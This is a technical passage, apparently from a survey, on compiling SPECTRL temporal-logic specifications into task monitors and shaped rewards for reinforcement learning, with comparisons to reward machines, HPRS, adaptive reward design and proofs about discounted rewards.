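This monitor differs slightly from the one the compiler's rules produce. `avoid O ∧ fuel > 0` is a single predicate, so the `ensuring` rule adds one register for it, for a total of three. The final reward is the same, but the rules' guard on leaving m₂ is weaker. The constraint wraps the whole sequence, so it plays no part in the join, and the guard checks only the robot's closeness to q, which is always positive by then. A robot that drove through O on its way to q would be stuck in m₂ in the published monitor, but under the rules it could go on to m₄ and receive 0. This difference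 affects learning because the shaped reward ranks every trajectory that ends in a final state above every trajectory that does not.

### When is a stage finished?

At step 2 the robot was already near q and the monitor could have moved to m₂, but in the table it stayed in m₁ and moved one step later. If it had moved at step 2, x₁ would have been 0.2 instead of 1, and the final reward would have been 0.2 instead of 0.5. Both choices are allowed because the monitor is nondeterministic, meaning that the robot's state and the registers do not always determine the next transition.

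The Boolean semantics only requires the trajectory to have some suitable cut between "reach q" and "reach p", and often there are several. Once the trajectory is complete, one could try every cut and keep the best. Jothimurugan notes that this would give a usable reward, but it would give the policy no information during the trip about which stage it was in. He therefore has the policy choose, at every step, both an action for the robot and one of the monitor's open transitions.

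The choice matters more when a constraint covers only part of the task. In `(reach q ensuring avoid O); reach p`, the robot has to avoid O for as long as the monitor is in m₁ or m₂, so the policy does best to leave m₂ as soon as it can. In the glass example from the previous section, `reach q; (reach p ensuring slow)`, the policy does better to wait. It can keep the monitor in m₂ while the robot drives fast with the glass, then move straight to the final state at the one step when the robot is slow and near p. This loophole is a transition in the monitor, and the learning algorithm can find it.

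### The augmented MDP

The compiler combines the robot's original MDP with the monitor into an augmented MDP. Each state is a triple (s, m, v) of the robot's state, the monitor state and the register values. In the robot example, s is a position and a fuel level, m is one of four monitor states, and v is four numbers. Each action is a pair (a, τ) of a movement and an open transition. The movement leads from s to s′ with the same probability P(s, a, s′) as before, while τ deterministically sets the next monitor state and register values. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms then apply, as they did with the one extra bit in the first section.

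A trajectory through the augmented MDP has the reward ρ if it ends in a final monitor state and −∞ otherwise. A robot that has never finished the task therefore gets −∞ every time, so the reward gives it no guidance. The next section explains how the compiler replaces −∞ with a reward for partial progress. The reward is also assigned to the whole trajectory, whereas common algorithms such as PPO and DDPG expect one at each step. Eappen and Jagannathan (2022), in *DistSPECTRL*, suggest giving the whole reward on the last transition and 0 on all the others.

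Jothimurugan and colleagues trained a policy with one neural network for each monitor state. Each network takes the robot's state and the registers as input and outputs a movement, along with a score for every transition out of that monitor state. The policy takes the open transition with the highest score. In the earlier example of the robot at (5, 0), one network controls the robot before it visits (5, 10) and another controls it afterwards.

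Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, object that using a separate network for every monitor state scales badly. That is a fair criticism for long tasks, because each network learns only from the steps the robot spends in its stage. But it applies to the policy rather than the monitor, since one could train a single network on the same augmented MDP with the monitor state as an extra input.

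If N robots each have K subtasks, a single monitor for all of them needs a state for every combination of stages, or about K^N states. Eappen and Jagannathan give each robot its own copy of the monitor, which reduces the total to about N·K. With five robots and four subtasks each, that is 20 states instead of 1,024. The robots then have to synchronise wherever the specification requires them to do something together, such as gathering at one point for an inspection.

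After training, the robot needs the monitor as well as the networks, because its sensors measure its position and fuel but not its stage in the task. Jothimurugan's controller carries the monitor as memory, which starts with q₀ and v₀. At each step, the controller passes the sensor readings and stored registers to the network for the current monitor state, sends the resulting movement to the motors, and uses the chosen transition to update the memory. The robot must therefore be able to measure its distance to O in operation, not only in the simulator.

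One of the reviewers of *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* asked whether an LSTM, a neural network that learns what to remember, could replace the task monitor. It could in principle, but it would have to learn from experience that a visit to q is worth remembering, whereas the monitor gets this from the specification. The LSTM would also provide no predefined stages at which to give partial credit.

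### Theorem 3.1

Theorem 3.1 of the 2019 paper states that the monitor agrees with the Boolean semantics. The projection of an augmented trajectory is the ordinary trajectory left after removing the monitor states, registers and transition choices. For any MDP and specification, a trajectory satisfies the specification if and only if it is the projection of some augmented trajectory with positive reward.

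Jothimurugan's thesis adds one step to the augmented trajectory. The 2019 definitions ignored a trajectory's last state, so the lag in the registers did not matter. The thesis counts the last state, so the monitor needs another step to read it. In the example, the robot arrives near p at step 7, but the monitor enters m₄ only as the robot leaves that state.

The proof goes by induction on the structure of the specification, with one case for each operator:

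- For `achieve b`, if b holds at some step, the monitor can wait in its first state until then and move on with a positive x. In the other direction, x can be positive only if the monitor moved at a step where b held.
- For `ensuring`, the smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are.
- For a sequence, the step at which the monitor takes the joining transition is the first step after the cut. The guard allows the move only if the first part has succeeded, and the second monitor starts afresh with the state that it reads there.
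- For a choice, the monitor goes into the half that belongs to a satisfied option.

Jothimurugan also proves, again by induction, several properties of the monitor's graph. Its only cycles are self-loops. The final states are exactly those whose only outgoing transitions are self-loops. Every state is reachable from the initial state and can reach a final state. Two states have at most one transition between them in each direction.

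Because a monitor has no cycles other than self-loops, it can change state only a limited number of times, however long the robot runs. The robot's monitor can change state at most three times. Each state therefore has a place in the order of the task, and the shaped reward uses that order to measure progress. The self-loops ensure that the policy always has at least one open transition.

A path to a final state in the graph does not mean that the robot can still succeed. In the published monitor, a robot that hits O before it reaches q leaves x₃ at 0. The path from m₂ to m₄ remains, but its guards can never be satisfied. The graph also doesn't show whether a task was possible to begin with. If p lies inside O, the compiler produces the same four states without a warning.

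The theorem also says only that some augmented trajectory with a positive reward exists. The policy still has to find it, and it has to pick the monitor's transitions as it goes, without knowing what will happen next. In a deterministic environment this costs nothing, because a policy can plan the whole trip and choose the transitions to match. When chance plays a part, it can cost a lot. Take a robot with the specification

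`(reach letter; reach office) or (reach parcel; reach warehouse)`

The robot passes the letter and then the parcel, and can't turn back. It then reaches a junction where only one road is open, either to the office or to the warehouse, with equal probability. A robot that takes the open road always satisfies the specification. But the monitor must enter one half or the other when the robot is at the letter or the parcel, before it reaches the junction. Whichever half the policy picks, it will earn a positive reward at most half the time. After a wrong guess, the reward gives the robot no reason to finish the other errand.

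A monitor without choices would avoid this. SPECTRL combines values only by taking their minimum or maximum, so the monitor could keep one number for each monitor state, the best value of any route to that state so far, and update them all at every step. Its reward would be positive exactly when the trajectory satisfied the specification. But the robot would no longer be in one stage at a time, which both the separate networks and the partial credit require.

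### Task monitors and reward machines

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, also add an automaton to the environment and let the policy see the automaton's state. The submitted version of the SPECTRL paper, *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, did not cite them, and a reviewer asked how SPECTRL differed. According to the reviewer's closing note, the reply was that SPECTRL compiles its automaton from a formula, whereas the user of a reward machine supplies it directly, and that SPECTRL's task monitor has registers. The reviewer found this reasonable and raised the paper's score.

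The first difference disappeared soon after the review. The same reviewer had pointed to work in progress that appeared the same year as *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019). *LTL and Beyond* translates formulas into reward machines in two steps. It first turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton with standard software, then attaches a reward to the automaton's accepting states. This works for several versions of temporal logic and for regular expressions. In one example, an agent has to gather wood and iron, in either order, before it goes to a factory to build a bridge. The formula for this task is short in LTL, but in SPECTRL the user has to write out both orders.

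SPECTRL still has an advantage in monitor size. Translating temporal logic can produce an automaton doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although Camacho and colleagues report that some tools work well in practice. SPECTRL's monitors have at most two states for each `achieve`. They are smaller partly because the language lacks "and" and "not", and partly because they leave choices to the policy, whereas a deterministic automaton has to track every possibility at once.

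Registers are a more lasting difference, though graded rewards don't require them. A reward machine outputs a whole reward function, so one stage can reward the robot for being close to q and the next for being close to p. But a machine with finitely many states can't store the exact distance by which the robot cleared an obstacle it has since left behind, so it can't compute SPECTRL's final reward.

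The monitor can decide whether a trajectory satisfies a specification from one bit per register, recording whether the value is positive. The registers therefore don't let a SPECTRL user specify any task that a finite automaton couldn't check. Their exact values measure how well the robot did the task, which is needed for partial credit. None of the four operators produces a counter, but Jothimurugan's definition of a monitor allows one. An update can be any function of the state and the registers, including "add 1", so a user could edit the compiled monitor to count visits to q.

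Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote in 2018 that counting would need an external memory, and left that to future work. Several later papers provide one. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds non-negative counters that influence the machine's transitions. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) builds reward machines on a language with variables, so one description covers a task such as "do this N times" for every N. An ordinary reward machine can handle any fixed N, but needs new states for each value.

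Distances are harder to handle than counts. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) includes numbers such as the distance to a goal in the reward, but the transitions still depend on true-or-false conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) handles only discrete, bounded numbers, because a continuous quantity would require infinitely many states in the equivalent ordinary reward machine. A distance in metres would first have to be divided into finitely many bins, whereas SPECTRL's registers can store it directly.

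The monitor most similar to SPECTRL's is probably the one Adalat and Belardinelli build from a quantitative version of LTLf, in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. It too is a compiled automaton with real-valued registers, which keep running minima and maxima. Unlike SPECTRL's, it supports "not" and "and" between whole tasks and leaves no transitions for the policy to choose. The user must scale every predicate to between 0 and 1, whereas SPECTRL accepts any number with the right sign. Their monitor also gives a reward at every step. They criticise SPECTRL's raw reward for being −∞ until its monitor reaches a final state, which is why SPECTRL depends so heavily on reward shaping.

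## Turning degrees of satisfaction into a shaped reward

SPECTRL's compiler replaces the raw reward's −∞ for an unfinished task with partial credit. It scores how well a trajectory meets each condition, then adds credit for the stages the robot has finished.

### Distances, minimum and maximum

The quantitative semantics gives every trajectory a number, also called its robustness, which is positive exactly when the trajectory satisfies the specification. It starts from the numbers that the user supplies for the predicates, such as 1 minus the distance to q, and combines them as follows:

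- The value of `achieve b` is the largest value of b at any step.
- The value of `φ ensuring b` is the smallest number among φ's value and the values of b at every step.
- For `φ₁ ; φ₂`, each possible cut has a value, which is the smaller of φ₁'s value before the cut and φ₂'s value after it. The sequence has the value of its best cut.
- The value of `φ₁ or φ₂` is the larger of the two values.

A minimum is positive only if all its entries are positive, and a maximum is positive if at least one entry is, so the sign agrees with the Boolean semantics. The table shows the predicate values for the trajectory that the monitor processed in the previous section, with q at (0, 4) and p at (4, 0).

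| Step | Position | reach q | reach p | avoid O | fuel > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −3 | −3 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | −1 | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | (0, 3.2) | 0.2 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 1 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 3.5) | −1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | (4, 4) | −3 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | (4, 2) | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | (4, 0.2) | −3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the trajectory after step 3 gives the first stage a value of 1 and the second a value of 0.8, so the cut has a value of 0.8. Cutting after step 2 gives 0.2, and no cut gives more than 0.8. The `ensuring` part then takes the smallest of 0.8, the closest distance to O (0.5) and the lowest fuel level (1), so the whole trajectory has a value of 0.5, the same as the monitor's final reward.

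If the trajectory had ended at step 6, its value would have been −1, because the robot was still 1 unit outside the region around p. So the quantitative semantics already gives partial credit for coming close. TLTL has the same kind of semantics, and Li and colleagues used the resulting number directly as the reward.

For a task with stages, taking the minimum can hide partial progress. A robot that stays at (0, 0) has a value of −3 because it is 4 units from q. A robot that drives to q and stays there has done half the task, but its value is also −3 because it is 4 units from p.

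### Credit for finished stages

SPECTRL's second layer uses the monitor to distinguish these two robots. It relies mainly on α(s, m, v), which measures how close the robot is to leaving monitor state m. The quantitative semantics assigns a value to the guard on each transition out of m, and α is the largest of these values, excluding the self-loop.

In the robot's monitor, α is 1 minus the distance to q in m₁, and 1 minus the distance to p in m₃. In m₂, α is the smallest of the values in registers x₁, x₃ and x₄. The policy therefore gets no credit for approaching p until it has moved the monitor to m₃.

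The formula also needs four constants:

- d(m), the depth of a monitor state, is the number of transitions on the longest path from the initial state to m, ignoring self-loops. In the robot's monitor the depths are 0, 1, 2 and 3.
- D is the largest depth, here 3.
- C_u is a number at least as large as the absolute value of α in any non-final state.
- C_ℓ is a number below every reward that a trajectory can earn by ending in a final state.

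Depth is measured along the longest path so that it increases with every move to a new monitor state. With the shortest path, m₃ and m₄ would both have depth 2, because the monitor can also go straight from m₂ to m₄.

Let m be the monitor state at the end of the trajectory. If m is final, the shaped reward equals the raw reward. Otherwise it is

R_s = (largest α since the monitor entered m) + 2C_u · (d(m) − D) + C_ℓ.

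Suppose C_u = 10. A robot that never leaves (0, 0) ends in m₁ with α = −3, and its reward is −3 + 20 · (0 − 3) + C_ℓ = −63 + C_ℓ. Another robot reaches q but drifts west to (−2, 4), where its monitor enters m₃. It comes no closer to p, which is 6 units away, so α = −5 and its reward is −5 + 20 · (2 − 3) + C_ℓ = −25 + C_ℓ. The second robot has the lower α but earns 38 more because it has finished a stage.

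The factor 2C_u keeps the stages apart. Since α lies between −10 and 10, the rewards for each stage fill a band 20 wide, and each extra unit of depth moves the band up by 20:

| Last monitor state | Depth | Shaped reward minus C_ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 0 | −70 to −50 |
| m₂ | 1 | −50 to −30 |
| m₃ | 2 | −30 to −10 |
| m₄ (final) | 3 | above 0 |

Depth counts the stages behind the robot and ignores those ahead, which can make the reward misleading when the specification has a choice. In `reach a or (reach b; reach c; reach e)`, the longer option has a final state at depth 5. With C_u = 10, a robot about to arrive at `a` scores roughly −100 + C_ℓ, while a robot that has been to `b` and is looking for `c` scores roughly −60 + C_ℓ, despite having much more left to do. Arriving at `a` would still earn more than either, but a learning algorithm that improves its policy in small steps may settle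 on the longer route first.

### Theorem 3.2

According to Theorem 3.2 of *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, if one augmented trajectory has a higher raw reward than another, it also has a higher shaped reward. If two trajectories end in different non-final states, the one that ends at the greater depth has a shaped reward at least as high as the other's.

For the first part, suppose that trajectory X has a higher raw reward than trajectory Y. X must end in a final state, because any other ending gives a raw reward of −∞, which cannot be higher than Y's. If Y also ends in a final state, both shaped rewards equal the raw ones, so the order stays the same. If Y does not, its depth is at most D − 1, so its shaped reward is at most C_u − 2C_u + C_ℓ. This is no more than C_ℓ, which is below X's reward by definition.

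The second part follows from the bands, because one more unit of depth adds 2C_u and the α term differs by at most 2C_u between two trajectories. The bands can touch at their edges, which is why the theorem is stated with "at least as high" and not "higher".

The theorem preserves the raw order even where users would want a different one. Under the compiler's rules, a robot that drives through O and goes on to p ends in a final state with a reward of 0. A robot that avoids O but stops 0.2 units outside the region around p gets a reward of −0.2 − 20 + C_ℓ, or −21.2 if C_ℓ = −1. Neither robot satisfies the specification, but the one that hit the obstacle gets a much higher reward.

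In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy always produces the same trajectory, so ranking policies is the same as ranking their trajectories. The policy with the highest shaped reward therefore also has the highest raw reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues limit their claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy to this case.

### Random environments

When outcomes are random, a policy can produce many trajectories, and the algorithm maximises their average reward. Transforming the reward can therefore change which policy has the highest average, even if it preserves the ranking of every pair of trajectories.

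Suppose the task is `achieve reach q`, with D = 1, C_u = 1 and C_ℓ = 0. Policy A always succeeds with a margin of 0.1, so its average reward is 0.10. Policy B succeeds 90% of the time with a margin of 1. In the other 10% it passes 1.1 units from q, so α = −0.1 and the shaped reward is −0.1 + 2 · (0 − 1) = −2.1. B's average reward is therefore 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 2.1 = 0.69, almost seven times A's, even though A has the higher satisfaction probability.

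A larger C_u increases the penalty for failure. With C_u = 10, the same failure scores −20.1 and B's average drops to −1.11, so A wins. But a policy that fails 4% of the time and otherwise has a margin of 1 would still average about 0.16 and beat A. With any finite penalty, a better margin can outweigh a low enough rate of failure.

Giving every success the same reward of 1 would remove the margins, but partial credit for failures can still favor a less reliable policy. With C_u = 1, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and fails badly, at −3 each time, averages 0.20, while one that succeeds 78% of the time and fails narrowly, at −2, averages 0.34. Shrinking the partial credit reduces this bias but makes the reward sparse again.

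Using robustness alone as the reward, as in TLTL, is worse in this respect, because B would then lose only 0.1 for each failure and average 0.89. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) states expected robustness as its objective, so a policy like B is the right answer there, but not for a user who cares about the satisfaction probability. The section on proofs covers how far any reward can avoid this problem.

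### When the minimum hides progress

The final reward in the robot's monitor is the smallest of four register values. In the example it was 0.5, the clearance at the obstacle, and it would still have been 0.5 if the robot had stopped exactly at p. Improving any condition except the worst one leaves the reward unchanged, which Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*.

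SPECTRL avoids shadowing between the stages of an unfinished task because depth records them separately. Shadowing remains in the final reward and within single predicates, even `reach`, whose distance is the larger of two coordinate differences. A robot that is 10 units west and 6 units south of its goal gets no credit for driving north until its eastward gap is less than 6.

One remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth function that depends on every entry. Li and colleagues (2017) use −(1/β) · log Σ exp(−βxᵢ), which differs from the true minimum by at most (log N)/β for N entries, so a larger β gives a closer approximation. They needed a smooth function to compute gradients and push each sampled trajectory towards higher robustness.

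The smoothed minimum can have the wrong sign when the true minimum is near zero. With β = 10, two entries of 0.05 give 0.05 − 0.069 = −0.019, so a trajectory that satisfies its specification gets a negative value. Smoothing can also change which trajectory is best unless β is large enough, although Li and colleagues state that it does not. With β = 10, entries of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.43, while entries of 0.49 and 5 give 0.49, so the second trajectory ranks higher even though its true minimum is lower.

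Varnai and Dimarogonas looked for a replacement that always has the right sign, and proved that no way of combining values can have the right sign, return x when every entry is x, and be smooth everywhere. With two entries, if the first is 0 and the second is positive, the result must be 0, because it has to change sign when the first entry does. The same holds with the entries swapped. So at (0, 0) the function has slope 0 along both axes, and if it is smooth, it must have slope 0 in every direction. But two equal entries of ε must give ε, so the result has slope 1 as ε increases, which is a contradiction.

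They therefore allowed kinks where two entries tie for the minimum, and built a weighted average that meets their other requirements. When all the entries are positive, entry x has weight exp(−ν(x − x_min)/x_min), where x_min is the smallest entry and ν sets how closely the average follows the minimum. With ν = 3, two entries of 0.5 have an average of 0.5, and raising one to 0.7 increases the average to about 0.55.

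Raising it further, to 1, brings the result back down to 0.52. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any function with all the properties they list must sometimes fall as an entry rises. A learning algorithm then gets a small penalty for improving a condition that is already well satisfied.

They tested the new function on a single task, in which a simulated robot had to keep visiting two small regions, with 25 runs per setting. It reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than the ordinary minimum. With a controller that nudged the robot towards the right timing, both functions found a feasible solution in every run. Without the controller, the minimum succeeded in 84% of runs and the new function in only 60%, because more of its runs got stuck on a route that the robot was too slow to follow. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and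 colleagues, 2021) later compared several such metrics as cost functions for simulated manipulation in two dimensions, and describes its results as initial.

### Units and walls

A minimum compares numbers, so the units of each predicate matter. If the robot measures fuel as a fraction of a full 8-litre tank instead of in litres, the last litre counts as 0.125. The fuel level then becomes the smallest register, and the reward no longer depends on how widely the robot clears the obstacle. In millilitres the same litre counts as 1,000, and fuel rarely affects the reward until the tank is nearly empty.

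Units also affect the partial credit through C_u. Suppose one stage of a kitchen task is to heat an oven from 20 to 200 degrees and another is to drive 3 metres to the table. C_u must be at least 180 to cover the oven, so each unit of depth adds at least 360 to the reward, while the whole drive changes it by 3. That change may be too small to guide an algorithm that adds random noise to its policy.

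The usual remedy is to divide each number by its largest possible value. Berducci and colleagues do this in HPRS by assuming that each predicate's number f has a known negative lower limit l and scoring it as 1 − min(0, f)/l. The score is 1 when the predicate holds and 0 at the worst possible violation. It gives no extra credit for margin, so driving well below the speed limit can't make up for being too close to a wall. The user still has to know the limits, and a very loose limit squeezes the scores of all realistic violations into a narrow range near 1. Normalising also doesn't prevent shadowing. When Berducci and colleagues tested TLTL, they found that one dominant requirement could mask the others even with well-normalised signals.

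Straight-line distance causes a different problem when an obstacle blocks the path. A reviewer of *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* asked whether physical barriers would trap the agent in a local optimum. Suppose the robot starts 3 units from q, with a long wall between them, 2 units from q. If it drives up to the wall and stays there, its best α is 1 − 2 = −1. If it sets off around the wall and runs out of time halfway, it may never get closer to q than its starting point, in which case its best α is −2 and it earns less than it would by staying at the wall.

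The reviewer accepted the answer that the test environment already had obstacles. But the robot in that simulation can pass through the obstacle, which exists only as a condition in the specification, so the test doesn't settle the question about solid walls.

It is better to measure distance along a route the robot can drive. Berducci and colleagues do this for their race car, setting its target as the fraction of the lap completed rather than the straight-line distance to the finish. The route is obvious on a track, but in a building someone has to supply a map or write the detour into the specification, as in `reach doorway; reach q`. Adding stages leaves less room for error in the distance function, but the user has to work out more of the route.

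### Rewards that come only at the end

The shaped reward is still one number for a whole trajectory. If a robot drives perfectly to q in 20 steps and then turns the wrong way, all its actions get the same low reward, and the algorithm needs many more runs to learn that the first 20 were good. Li and colleagues noted the same problem with TLTL in 2016. A common method evaluates each action using only the rewards that come after it, but a temporal logic reward depends on the whole trajectory, so they gave every time step the same weight in the update.

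Jothimurugan and colleagues avoided the issue by training with augmented random search, an algorithm that makes random changes to a policy's parameters and keeps moving in the directions that raise the total reward. It needs only the total reward from each run. In the DistSPECTRL version for PPO and DDPG, Eappen and Jagannathan give the whole reward on the last transition. Each run's total is unchanged, so Theorem 3.2 still applies.

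Discounting complicates this only when runs differ in length. If every run lasts H steps, discounting multiplies every total by the same factor. If runs can end early, a negative reward shrinks toward zero the longer the agent delays the end of the run, so the agent gains by stalling.

Each robot in DistSPECTRL has its own shaped reward. When the robots have to synchronise, they take the transition that most of them vote for. With PPO, three simulated robots reached satisfaction rates of 97% or more on four navigation tasks. Larger teams were harder to train, so Eappen and Jagannathan trained them in small groups and then merged the groups. They added (2D + 1)C_u to the reward at each merger so that later stages of training would give more reward than earlier ones, much as SPECTRL's depth term does. For ten robots with two shared goals, this raised satisfaction from 72% to 97%, although a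 single central controller reached 99%. These results show that a late reward can work on such tasks, but Eappen and Jagannathan did not compare it with a reward given at every step.

### HPRS: a potential for every step

At each step, HPRS gives a base reward of 1 if the target holds and 0 otherwise, plus the change in a potential, Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), following the method of Ng, Harada and Russell described in the first section.

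Ψ(s) is a sum with one term for each requirement. Each term is the requirement's score multiplied by the scores of all requirements ranked above it. Safety requirements score 1 or 0, while targets and comfort requirements use the normalised score described above.

The race car has one safety requirement, one target and five comfort requirements. Halfway round the track, with all the comfort requirements met, its potential is 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 5 · 0.5 = 2.5 for comfort, a total of 4. Advancing by 1% of the lap raises the potential by 0.01 + 5 · 0.01 = 0.06, and the car receives that increase as reward immediately. If it touches a wall, the safety score becomes 0 and so does every product, so the car loses all 4 points at that step. The designer doesn't have to choose weights, because the ranking of the requirements determines them in each state.

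Berducci and colleagues conclude that HPRS leaves the optimal policy unchanged when there is no discounting. Along a trajectory, the changes in potential add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. The first state's potential is fixed, but the last state's can vary unless the potential has the same value wherever an episode ends. Their formula does not include that condition, so the result can fail.

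For example, suppose car A always completes the lap but finishes with comfort scores of 0.5. Its final potential is 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5, so its total with the base reward is 5.5 before subtracting the starting potential. Car B completes the lap 90% of the time with perfect comfort, for a total of 8. The rest of the time it drives comfortably but runs out of time at 90% of the lap, for a total of 6.4. B's average total is 7.84, which is higher than A's even though A has the higher base reward. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode ranks A above B again.

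The experiments also used the training software's default discount factor of 0.99, but the formula has no discount. The potentials therefore don't fully cancel, and the car collects about 1% of its current potential at every step. This means the guarantee covers a slightly different problem from the one the cars trained on. The comparisons with hand-designed rewards show how well HPRS does in practice.

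SPECTRL's monitor could also supply a potential. Because α + 2C_u · d(m) depends only on the augmented state, a user could add its change to the reward at each step, set the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, and give a reward of 1 for success. The optimal policy would then maximize the probability of satisfaction in the augmented MDP, even in random environments. This would avoid the problem with policies A and B. Camacho and colleagues shaped their reward machines similarly, using a potential over the automaton's states.

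The drawback of setting the potential to 0 at the end is that the last step cancels the shaping reward from the earlier steps. A run that fails at the last stage therefore gets the same total as one that fails at the first. If the task is impossible, for instance because someone has locked the office, every policy is optimal, and the agent has no incentive to complete the stages that are still possible.

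### Adaptive rewards

In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) want the agent to get as far through a task as it can, even if it can't finish. They translate the task formula into a finite automaton and give each state a distance to acceptance. This distance counts the remaining transitions, with more weight on those that fewer combinations of events can trigger. The agent earns a reward whenever the distance falls. The user doesn't have to supply numbers for the predicates, but the agent gets credit only for reaching a goal, not for moving towards it.

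In their own example, a reward of this kind gives a higher return, meaning discounted total reward, to a policy that fails the task than to one that completes it. An agent on a grid has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. Collecting each flag brings the automaton one unit closer to acceptance and earns 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. One policy collects the blue flag in 10 steps but then can't reach the orange one in time, so its return is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. Another collects the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34.

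Kwon and colleagues also tried a small penalty for each step without progress. This made things worse, because the best of the three policies they considered was then to walk straight to the yellow flag, which ends the episode after 5 steps and stops the penalties.

The solution adjusts the reward during training. After every N episodes, it checks how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds too rarely, it adds a large constant θ to the distance of every automaton state except those closer to acceptance than any the agent has reached. In the example, with θ = 100, the reward for the last flag rises from 1 to 101. The return of the policy that completes the task is now 13.85, while the other policy's return is still 0.39.

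Kwon and colleagues prove that, if θ is large enough, a finite number of such updates produces a reward whose optimal policy makes the best possible progress. But their measure of progress counts an automaton state as reached if the policy has any chance of reaching it. A policy that completes the task in one run out of a hundred therefore counts as completing it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a high probability of satisfaction. The method usually learned faster than reward machines with potential-based shaping. But in a noisy office world it lagged behind two of them, possibly because the agent had settled on the nearer coffee machine, which made the rest of the trip longer.

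### Learning the stages instead of compiling them

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (November 2026) uses a neural network, the predictor, to estimate from the trajectory so far the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. It uses no automaton or shaped reward. The policy network, or actor, receives the current state and the predictor's internal features. The idea is that a good estimate requires information about which stage of the task the agent is in, so those features can replace the automaton's state.

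The reward still comes only at the end. To give rare successes more influence on training, the method weights each trajectory by exp(βR), where R is its reward, and compares that weight with the batch average. In one grid task, the agent must do one subtask n times and then a second subtask n times, and its reward is n. The average reward reached 7.4 with β = 10 but stayed at 1.0 with β = 1.

In a simulated task, a four-legged robot had to keep visiting landmarks, avoid another landmark and stay clear of a second robot. The actor-predictor method ended with an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER, which rewards progress through an automaton. The actor-predictor method was the slowest to converge, which the paper attributes to its lack of an automaton and of a shaped reward. A simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from the predictor's features more than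 99% of the time, so the network had learned the task's stages without being given the automaton.

The theory behind the method assumes that different stages lead to clearly different chances of success under the policy that produced the training data. This assumption can fail early in training. If the robot never completes the task, its chance of success is close to 0 in every stage, so the predictor can't learn to tell the stages apart. SPECTRL's monitor, by contrast, distinguishes the stages from the first run. In the four-legged robot tests, episodes shorter than 135 to 150 simulated seconds made the reward too sparse.

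## What has been proved about learning from such specifications

When outcomes are random, SPECTRL's shaped reward can rank an unreliable policy above a reliable one. A different reward might do better, but *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves limits on what any reward can achieve when the environment's probabilities are unknown. Other proofs cover a single trained controller in an environment with known dynamics.

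### When a translation into rewards is correct

A translation takes the states, the actions, the starting state, the predicates that hold in each state, and the specification, and returns a reward. It may not use the transition probabilities P, because the learning algorithm doesn't know them. Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality preserving if, for every P, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification.

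They also define a more permissive kind of translation, the sampling-based reduction, which may change the environment as well as the reward, provided that anyone with a simulator of the old environment can simulate the new one without knowing P. SPECTRL's augmented MDP meets this condition, since simulating a step only requires moving the robot and updating the monitor. But SPECTRL's translation does not preserve optimality. In the earlier example with the letter and the parcel, a policy that maximises the reward may satisfy the specification only half the time, although another policy always satisfies it.

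### Why discounting fails even for "reach q"

Reinforcement learning most commonly uses a discounted sum of rewards. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward is correct in every environment, even for the simple task of reaching a goal.

Their counterexample has four states. From the start, action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, where at each step the agent moves to the goal with a small probability and otherwise stays put. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so a₂ is the better choice whenever p₁ is below 1.

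Suppose that p₁ is 0.9 and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it arrives. The expected discounted rewards are then:

| Discount factor γ | Chance of moving on, per step | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.99999 | 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

With γ = 0.99 the agent takes the risky action. Raising γ corrects this, but the agent takes the risky action again if the wait is long enough. The designer has to choose γ without knowing P, so for every γ there is an environment in which it is too low.

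The proof covers every reward, not only a reward of 1 on arrival. Suppose a designer has fixed γ and a reward between 0 and 1 for each step. In an environment where a₁ always reaches the goal and a₂ leads to a waiting state that the agent can never leave, a correct reward must favour a₁ by some gap ε. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t add up to less than ε/2. Now let the agent leave the waiting state, but so rarely that it is almost certainly still there at step t. The total for a₂ barely changes, so a₁ still earns more, even if p₁ drops slightly below 1. But a₂ now reaches the goal with probability 1 and a₁ doesn't, so the reward favours the wrong action.

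By the same argument, a reward that depends on the whole history also fails, so SPECTRL's registers would not help. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives the same result for "always stay safe".

### Long-run averages

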